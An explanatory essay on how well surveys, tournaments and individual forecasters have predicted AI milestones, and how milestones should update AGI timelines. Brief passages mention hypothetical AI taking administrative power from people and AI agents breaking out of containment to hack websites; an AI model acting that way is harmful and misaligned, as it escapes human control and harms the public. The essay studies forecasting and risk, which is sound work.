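Katja Grace's team surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The team wrote a list of tasks after interviewing machine learning researchers, and respondents only estimated when AI would be able to do them. The list had 32 tasks in 2016 and 39 in 2023, from playing Angry Birds to proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. In 2023 each respondent received four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. Half of the respondents estimated the years by which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do a task, and the others estimated the chance that it could do so within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

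The 2023 respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Their dates for human-level performance were much later, and depended on whether the question was about tasks or occupations:

| Survey | 50% date, every task (HLMI) | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

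The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the 15 months that included the release of ChatGPT. The dates for individual tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Grace and colleagues also compared 18 tasks with the 2016 answers and found that 15 had moved later, even though the HLMI date had moved 14 years earlier. These changes are compatible, but together they suggest that the HLMI date reflects the general mood about AI more than progress on particular tasks.

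The gap between tasks and occupations is also too persistent to be a fluke of one survey. The order of the questions probably explains part of it. People who got the occupation version first gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then named and dated a job they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. They had therefore just thought about the hardest case they could find when they gave a date for all occupations. People who got the HLMI version had no such prompt and may have pictured a typical task. Only they were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

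As a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and projected that rate forward. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. The same survey therefore put human-level AI 19, 24 or 93 years away, depending on the question, so asking whether "AI researchers" were right about AGI makes little sense without saying which answer is meant.

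The forecast date also depends on how the survey answers are analysed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both take judgement. Baobao Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 answers differently and got an HLMI date of 2058 instead of 2061.

*Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey that Zhang and colleagues ran in late 2019, collected usable forecasts from 296 researchers. Its target was easier than Grace's because machines did not have to beat people at every task. Yet the forecast date for a 50% chance of reaching it was 2060, two years later than the date for the harder target in the reanalysed 2016 survey. Respondents may have been forecasting human-level AI in general, whatever the exact wording of the question.

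The same team recontacted everyone who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 people's new answers to their earlier ones. Their 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The shift isn't statistically significant and could be chance in a group that small, but there is no sign that three years of watching AI had brought these people closer to a settled view. The new respondents expected an AI-written bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 respondents had said 2059.

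### How the 2016 answers held up

Each date in these surveys is the point by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of achieving a task. If they were well calibrated, AI should achieve about half of the tasks after their forecast dates, so it is fair to judge the forecasts by whether early and late achievements balance.

In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 tasks from the 2016 survey and concluded that the experts' forecasts had been, on the whole, "just right", but there were large errors in both directions. Respondents had expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it in 2022. They had expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within six years, but robots still couldn't in 2023. AI also hadn't mastered Angry Birds, which was expected to be one of the easiest tasks.

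The errors have since grown. A 2016 forecast gave AI a 50% chance of routinely finding and proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals by about 2059. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions. This doesn't quite meet the milestone, which also requires AI to come up with the theorems, but the rest seems very unlikely to take another 33 years. Laundry folding is at least four years behind its forecast date, since in February 2026 robots could do it only in the laboratory.

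More recent respondents seem to have done no better on mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd thinks AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years.

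### Tournaments

Survey respondents know AI but may have no practice at forecasting, whereas tournaments recruit experienced forecasters to answer narrower questions that will resolve sooner.

In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) graded the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and economic indicators.

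In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters expected 12.7% after a year on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the best score was 50.3%, which they hadn't expected until 2025. Their forecasts were also too low for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects (forecast 57.1%, actual 67.5%), and slightly too low for a video-recognition test. Their only forecast that was too high was for a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them (forecast 70.4%, actual 66.6%). Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the forecasters did.

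The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was the most ambitious of these exercises. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, gave them 172 questions, and had them try to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have resolved. On four of the AI questions, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

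| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Forecasters grade probabilities like these with a score that adds up over many questions. One common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95, the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

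Language models improved faster than most people expected, and this led to all four of the superforecasters' bad scores in the tournament. It is therefore fairer to count the scores as one large error than as four independent mistakes.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so the two groups had almost the same accuracy across the 38 questions. The climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In all six cases, the experts were more optimistic about their own field than the superforecasters were. This optimism made their forecasts more accurate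 on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their better AI scores may owe as much to optimism as to knowledge.

Neither group could beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The choice of questions favored these rules, since many were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still was no more accurate than extending the trend.

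### A year or two ahead

The newer exercises ask about the next year or two. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. They were not a typical crowd, since half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
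|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software issues | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

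These five benchmark forecasts were far more accurate than those from the earlier tournaments. Two were almost exact. Only one was too high, although a crowd that expects HLMI by 2030 might have been expected to overestimate progress on all five.

The largest error was underestimating revenue, partly because the survey's organisers supplied an outdated starting figure. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct rate at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. They overestimated public alarm, forecasting that 2% of Americans would call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

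Forecasts of AI milestones can go out of date quickly. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the results of a November and December 2025 survey of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of experts. The median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

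The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still too low, though it's hard to say by how much. Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems.

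Forecasts of FrontierMath scores are better evidence. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. These forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's. AI reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd attributes the low 2026 forecast partly to treating a rise from 2% to 4% as only two percentage points, when at low scores it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

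Extending the trend is good advice, but the forecast depends on where the forecaster decides the trend began. This is easiest to see with odds. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49 on solving a problem, and 40.7% means odds of about 0.69 to 1, which is 34 times better. Another year of the same progress would multiply the odds by 34 again and bring the score to 96%, which would have been an excellent forecast for the end of 2026. But that calculation starts from the score before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. If the trend starts from o3's 24% instead, the same method gives only 60%.

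The panel's other short-range forecasts have also mostly been too low. In May, METR's time horizon nearly reached the levels forecast for the end of 2026. According to Todd, most panellists expected people to use AI in 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach a yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

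Some of the longer-range forecasts already look too late. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median dates for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks as 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. METR's latest results suggest that the best models may be at about that level now. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A valid solution in 2026 would be consistent with that forecast. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which is more revealing because the deadline was closer.

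A median also doesn't show how much a panel disagrees. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, so some of them anticipated the progress that the median forecast missed.

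### Predictions that people grade themselves

Individual lists are less rigorous, but they cover things that benchmarks leave out. In January 2026 the author of Planned Obsolescence picked two tasks in each of five categories, one that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. The author's verdicts on 13 August were:

| Category | 80% task | 20% task |
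|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Done | Not done |
| Logistics | Unclear (children's party) | Far off (wedding) |
| Video | Nearly (four-minute story) | Not done (festival-quality film) |
| Designing games | Probably done | Not done |
| Mathematics | Done | Done in spirit |

The author concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but the tally alone doesn't support that. If each task was equally likely to be completed at any point in the year, the stated probabilities imply that about 3.1 of the ten should have been done by mid-August. Two clearly were, and a generous grader would count four. The list therefore looks well calibrated overall, and the impression of speed comes from mathematics, where AI passed the harder task months before the year ended. In January, several people whose views the author respects had called the predictions too bullish.

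The heads of AI companies have a reputation for being much too bullish, and the evidence on them conflicts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known public predictions by September and marked four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
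- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The one correct forecast was that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who heard "six months" and assumed six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

Both can be right, because predictions in the ledger either pass or fail, while Todd measures the delay. A prediction that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger but a decent forecast for someone planning for the next decade. The ledger is also anonymous and is meant to collect the loudest predictions, which are probably more extreme than average. Self-grading has the opposite weakness, since people who volunteer to grade their old forecasts may be those who expect to look good, though Todd reports two clear misses out of five formal forecasts.

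### What came early and what came late

AI has reached mathematics milestones earlier than forecast in nearly every exercise that covered them: the 2016 and 2024 surveys, Steinhardt's forecasts, the 2022 tournament, the expert panel and the Planned Obsolescence list. The one exception is the 2025 survey, whose forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact. Programming milestones have usually come early too, though scores on SWE-bench Verified were lower than forecast.

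The most expensive missed forecasts have been about self-driving cars. In 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In August 2025 Waymo, the leading American operator, had about 2,000, in a country with some 280 million registered vehicles. The researchers in Grace's surveys noticed the slow progress, and in 2022 they gave later dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople than respondents had in 2016. Of the four occupations, only AI researcher was given an earlier date. Hinton's prediction about radiologists also failed, because reading scans was only part of the job.

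Forecasts about everyday errands are harder to judge. The children's party had an 80% chance and may or may not have happened, so the forecast was off by a little at most. The wedding had a 20% chance and hasn't happened, as the author expected. Errands seem late mainly by comparison with mathematics, because a person who can settle an open question in graph theory can usually handle errands too.

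Forecasters have not consistently overestimated how much people will use AI. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey, apart from revenue, largely supports the view that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its use. The writer Dwarkesh Patel has expressed roughly this view, saying that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, and useful as slowly as people with long timelines expect. But revenue is a large exception, and the share of work tasks done with AI's help also beat its forecast. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

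The direction of the errors has also changed over time. Prieto found that forecasts made from 2019 were too high on economic indicators, while those made in 2025 were too low on revenue. Lowering every economic forecast to correct for the first tournament's errors would have made the 2025 revenue forecasts even less accurate. The bias on benchmarks has been steadier, but it almost disappeared in 2025, when the forecasters had just seen o3's results and many already expected rapid progress.

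### Does accuracy on near milestones carry over to distant ones?

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants who were accurate about the near term held much the same spread of views about the long run as those who were inaccurate. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Forecasters hope to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but these results give them little basis for doing so.

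This finding shows only that accurate participants don't agree with each other about the distant future. Nobody can test whether they predict it better than other participants until some distant questions resolve. The accuracy scores also covered topics other than AI, so a participant could do well by being right about hydrogen prices, which is little evidence of good judgement about AI. And with only 38 questions, several of them driven by the same surprise, luck has a large effect on who looks accurate, which makes any real correlation look smaller than it is.

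The 2025 survey, which asked only about AI, had a similar result. People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later, and the second group's slight lead could be due to chance. One reason is that people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who at the time expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Erdil's view is compatible with benchmark scores rising quickly. He thinks they are a poor measure of how close AGI is, so no FrontierMath result can settle the disagreement.

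Forecasters who do well one year don't necessarily do well the next. Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 in the 2025 survey, but in March 2026 she wrote that she had underestimated AI capabilities again.

More evidence will come in 2030, when the next set of tournament questions resolves, though one of them will help little in deciding whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters. That question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he hasn't, their squared-error scores will be 0.008 and 0.0001, a difference so small that it would hardly affect anyone's ranking. If he has, both groups will have done terribly, with scores of 0.83 and 0.98.

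The LEAP panel is better designed for this purpose because it asks the same people to forecast the same quantity for 2026, 2030 and 2040. In a few years, researchers should be able to check whether the people who were closest on the 2026 figures were also closest on the 2030 ones. The 2040 forecasts can't be checked until 2040, which may be too late to help anyone prepare for AGI.

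## How much should a milestone change a timeline?

A forecaster could correctly predict every benchmark score for next year and still not know what those scores imply about AGI. That depends on how much more likely the scores are if AGI is close than if it is far off. Bayes' rule uses this comparison to update the probability that AGI is close.

Suppose you give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2032, and you are watching for a milestone, such as an AI running a shop at a profit for a year. You think AI has an 80% chance of reaching it by the end of 2027 if AGI is coming by 2032, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Out of 100 futures that match these beliefs, AGI arrives by 2032 in 30, and AI reaches the milestone in 24 of those. It also reaches the milestone in 28 of the other 70. So if AI reaches the milestone, AGI arrives by 2032 in 24 of the 52 futures still possible, and your estimate should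 rise to about 46%. If it doesn't, AGI arrives by 2032 in only six of the remaining 48, and your estimate should fall to 12.5%.

It is quicker to work with odds:

> odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Passing the shop milestone has a ratio of 80/40, or 2, which raises your odds from 3:7 to 6:7. Missing it has a ratio of 20/60, or 1/3, which lowers them from 3:7 to 1:7.

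If AI instead has a 75% chance of passing even when AGI isn't coming by 2032, the ratio is only 80/75, and passing moves your estimate from 30% to 31%. The shop is just as impressive as before, but your estimate barely changes because you expected AI to pass either way.

The table adds more invented milestones. The last column is the average size of the shift, weighted by how likely you think AI is to pass or miss each one.

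| Milestone | Chance of passing if AGI comes by 2032 | Chance if not | Estimate after passing | Estimate after missing | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | 80% | 40% | 46% | 12.5% | 16.8 points |
| Likely either way | 80% | 75% | 31% | 26% | 2.1 points |
| Almost certain either way | 99% | 90% | 32% | 4% | 3.8 points |
| Long shot linked to AGI | 10% | 2% | 68% | 28% | 3.4 points |
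| Long shot unrelated to AGI | 5% | 5% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

The almost certain milestone is worth watching only in case AI misses it. Reaching either of the two unlikely milestones would be about equally surprising, but only one should change your timeline, so surprise alone isn't evidence that AGI is near.

The possible shifts, weighted by their probabilities, also have to cancel out. In the shop example, a 52% chance of rising to 46% and a 48% chance of falling to 12.5% average to 30%, the starting estimate. People who fully expect next year's news to shorten their timelines should therefore shorten them today.

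"Not by 2032" covers both 2035 and never, which complicates the update. Suppose you give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2032, a 40% chance between 2033 and 2050, and a 30% chance of coming later or never. Suppose also that a milestone has an 80% chance of happening in either of the first two cases but only 10% in the third. If it happens, "later or never" drops from 30% to 5%, and "by 2032" rises to 41%. But the odds of "by 2032" against "2033 to 2050" are still 3 to 4. The milestone is strong evidence against "later or never", but it doesn't help you choose between the two earlier periods.

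### Asking experts what would change their minds

There is no record of how often a given milestone came shortly before AGI, so forecasters have to estimate these likelihoods using judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to collect such judgements systematically.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. The question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, meaning that the world's population falls below 5,000 and AI is a direct cause. The same method could be used to forecast when AGI will arrive.

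Each person gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would change it a lot. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, either on its own or given that an earlier event had happened. Because events could depend on earlier ones, the answers formed trees.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. For example, a worry about AI taking administrative power away from people became a list of thresholds. One is met if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for more than a year. Another is met if they keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

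Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how their probability of extinction would change if it happened and if it didn't. From these forecasts, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's "value of information", which follows the same principle as the last column of the table above. An event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen scores low, because the forecaster doesn't expect to learn much from watching for it.

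They compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two existing platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 the ratio was 11, but that difference could be due to chance. These are some of the scores, as a share of the highest possible value:

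| Question | Where it came from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI takes away administrative power, as described above | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| The bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on the Turing test | Platform | 0.27% |
| Machines reach parity with human intelligence | Platform | 0.14% |

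The last two rows are traditional AGI milestones, and they would hardly have changed these forecasters' minds about extinction. They might be better evidence about when AGI will arrive. A superforecaster who learned that machines had matched human intelligence could move every AGI forecast to the present and still think extinction very unlikely.

"Nine times as informative" is also less impressive than it sounds. Even the best question scored only about 6% of the maximum, so these people did not expect any single event to come close to settling the matter. The ten platform questions were also easy to beat, because nobody had selected them for what they would imply about something else. Platforms attract forecasters with questions that are interesting in themselves.

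The study was small, and its eight forecasters had to make quick judgements about low probabilities and distant events. They tended to value questions about concrete harm, whereas the experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. But all the experts were very worried about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference could come from expertise or from how worried people already were.

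The biggest uncertainty is whether people know what would change their minds. Someone can easily say in an interview that an event would double their estimate, then explain the event away once it happens. McCaslin and colleagues suggest starting to check this in 2030, when the first questions resolve.

The whole process took more than 20 interviews, which is too much work for most topics. Some versions are easier. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast extinction given that each of the four most informative events does or doesn't happen. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests borrowing another person's set of questions and filling in your own probabilities. If you and that person agree on how likely an event is but not on what it would imply, waiting for the event won't make you agree.

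Sarma and colleagues recommend also conditioning forecasts on things somebody controls, by asking how timelines differ under different investments or diplomatic strategies. A 20% chance of an event doesn't help an official who wants to know whether a particular policy would change that chance.

### What does mathematics predict?

In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel publicly shortened his AI forecast and explained which evidence changed his mind. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

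Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Then on 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI posed to its model. Of these, 63% are full solutions, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

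These 372 solutions overlap as evidence about AGI because they came from one model, and anyone who had seen it solve the first few dozen should have expected many of the others. The number of attempts also matters because a list of successes looks the same whether the model tried 400 problems or 40,000.

Patel concedes that AI has made most progress on the parts of mathematics where answers are easy to check, such as finding counterexamples. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer classify only 78 of the 372 results as counterexamples, so AI's success is broader than that example suggests. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics.

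Patel thinks this limitation matters much less in AI research. A proof that adds no understanding is worth relatively little to mathematicians, but AI companies want a training method that works, even if no one can explain why. Trying thousands of ideas and connecting those from neighbouring fields would therefore be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told him that people could have invented it two years earlier.

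Some of his other evidence is more direct. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of the company's use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. For forecasting the automation of AI research, figures like these should have a higher likelihood ratio than a theorem, because they directly measure AI's contribution to AI research.

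Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work of building AGI, and that Patel had skipped it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also paid for a study of language models' initial training between 2019 and 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did, but that the data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which is ordinary work for machine learning researchers.

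That answer is reasonable for prediction and games, but it doesn't show that anyone can measure everything a general intelligence needs. Patel himself says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editing. His forecast depends on narrow success in AI research soon producing general ability.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that step. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project two weeks later in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, and each improvement speeds up the next. To produce a decade of progress in six months, this loop has to continue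 through many orders of magnitude before it stops. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10% to 20% chance of that in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

Erdil had given a broader reason for a late date on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025. He said there is no trend line that leads to full automation, although people extrapolate from fast progress to dates like 2027 or 2030. He pointed to how much of the economy AI had actually automated. The episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when farming, transport, law and finance all had to change alongside the engines. On this view, full automation requires many things besides very clever AI.

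Progress in mathematics surprised Erdil too. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he says he was too pessimistic about that progress in a November 2023 debate. His timeline has since shortened, from 2045 or later in spring 2025 to 2040 now, but it is still ten years longer than Patel's. He has generally regarded agency, common sense and physical work as harder for AI than specialised skills like mathematics. So while Patel uses progress in mathematics to predict what will happen to AI research, and AI research to predict everything else, Erdil seems to treat it mainly as evidence that AI will do well at other specialised skills.

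Suppose two people both give AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and both think the mathematical results of 2026 had an 80% chance of happening if AGI was that close. One thinks they had a 20% chance of happening otherwise, and the other thinks 60%. The first should now raise their estimate of AGI by 2030 to 50%, and the second to 25%. More theorems of the same kind won't settle the disagreement, because the two disagree about how strongly such theorems indicate that AGI is near.

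Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both would be impressive, and folding laundry would end a long run of missed forecasts. But he already expects both and his timeline is still 2040, so neither should change that date much if it happens.

The automation of AI research would be a better test, because either result would be informative. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not in 2027, say 55%. Suppose someone with Erdil's outlook says 10%, which is a guess, and you trust the two views equally. If it happens, your trust in Kokotajlo's view should rise from 50% to 85%. If it doesn't, your trust in the slower view should rise to 67%. People would have to agree beforehand on what counts as automating AI research.

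Erdil and Kokotajlo did agree, without needing a milestone to settle it, that a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is already high enough that society needs a plan for one.

### Is there a fire alarm for AGI?

Bayes' rule describes how one person should respond to evidence, but it doesn't cover whether a whole field will respond together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than 20 years, argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that the field won't.

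It starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. People check whether others look worried while trying to look calm themselves, so each person concludes from the others' calm that nothing is wrong.

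Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm solves this problem without adding much information. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But an alarm lets everybody know that everybody else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He thinks no event will do this for AGI, because after each advance some respected people will still say that AGI is decades away, and anyone who acts as if it were close will risk looking foolish.

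Yudkowsky also argues that a breakthrough can look distant even to the people about to make it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years off, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. These cases show that experts can underestimate how close a breakthrough is, but Yudkowsky chose them to make that point, and plenty of inventors have been sure they would succeed and then failed.

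Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, replied in a 2021 essay, *Beyond Fire Alarms*, that an alarm is the wrong model for how groups come to take a danger seriously. They often do so without any single signal, through arguments, smaller warnings and a few people willing to be the first to look silly. If she is right, the lack of an alarm for AGI is normal and not especially worrying.

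The events of 2026 give some support to both. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that sceptical computer scientists used to say AI would give plenty of warning before it became dangerous. They said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites together, or solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium problems. Aaronson, a computer scientist himself, says he would have agreed 20 years ago. By September 2026 he thought these signs had appeared, and he complained of a "neverending shell game" in which people deny having doubted the latest feat and then name the next one as the real test.

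That is what Yudkowsky predicted, although Aaronson is relying on memory and names no one. The sceptics had given AI a very low likelihood of solving a Millennium problem unless something enormous was happening. Once AI solved one, they talked as if the likelihood had been high all along. People sometimes have a good reason to revise a likelihood afterwards, as they did with chess, but if they do this after every milestone, no milestone can change their belief.

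Yet Aaronson and Patel both changed their minds, partly because of mathematics, so milestones can persuade individuals. Yudkowsky could accept this, since he was writing about general agreement, and there was none about GPT-6 Astra in September. Sarma and colleagues also find that people inside organisations often reach very different conclusions despite having similar training and the same data.

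Their triggers for reassessment make agreement less necessary, because officials decide in advance which evidence should prompt which decision. Safety and security measures would depend on what AI can do, such as whether it gives attackers an advantage over defenders in cybersecurity. Help for workers could wait until job losses or productivity changes appear in the data, and investment in innovation would continue regardless of timelines. An agency using this approach still has to act when a trigger occurs, and its staff may also want to look calm. But they would be arguing about whether one written condition has been met, and wouldn't need to debate when AGI will arrive.

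## How do timeline models chain milestones together?

A timeline model divides the way to AGI into stages and estimates how long each one will take. It might forecast when AI will write code as well as the best engineers, then when it will do research as well as the best researchers, then when it will beat experts at everything else. Separate estimates let readers see exactly which stages they disagree about. But most people misjudge how the uncertainties in the stages combine, so it helps to do some arithmetic before looking at a real model.

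### Adding up the steps

Suppose AGI by 2035 requires three steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening in time given that the one before it has. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so at least one step will probably not happen in time, even though each is likely given the one before it.

This method can make almost anything look improbable. If you split each of the three steps in two and mistakenly give each half a 70% chance, the total falls from 34% to 12%, even though the steps cover the same events. Each half should get about 84%, so that the two together still come to 70%. The calculation also assumes that AGI requires all three steps. If another route has a 30% chance of working when the chain fails, the total rises from 34% to 54%.

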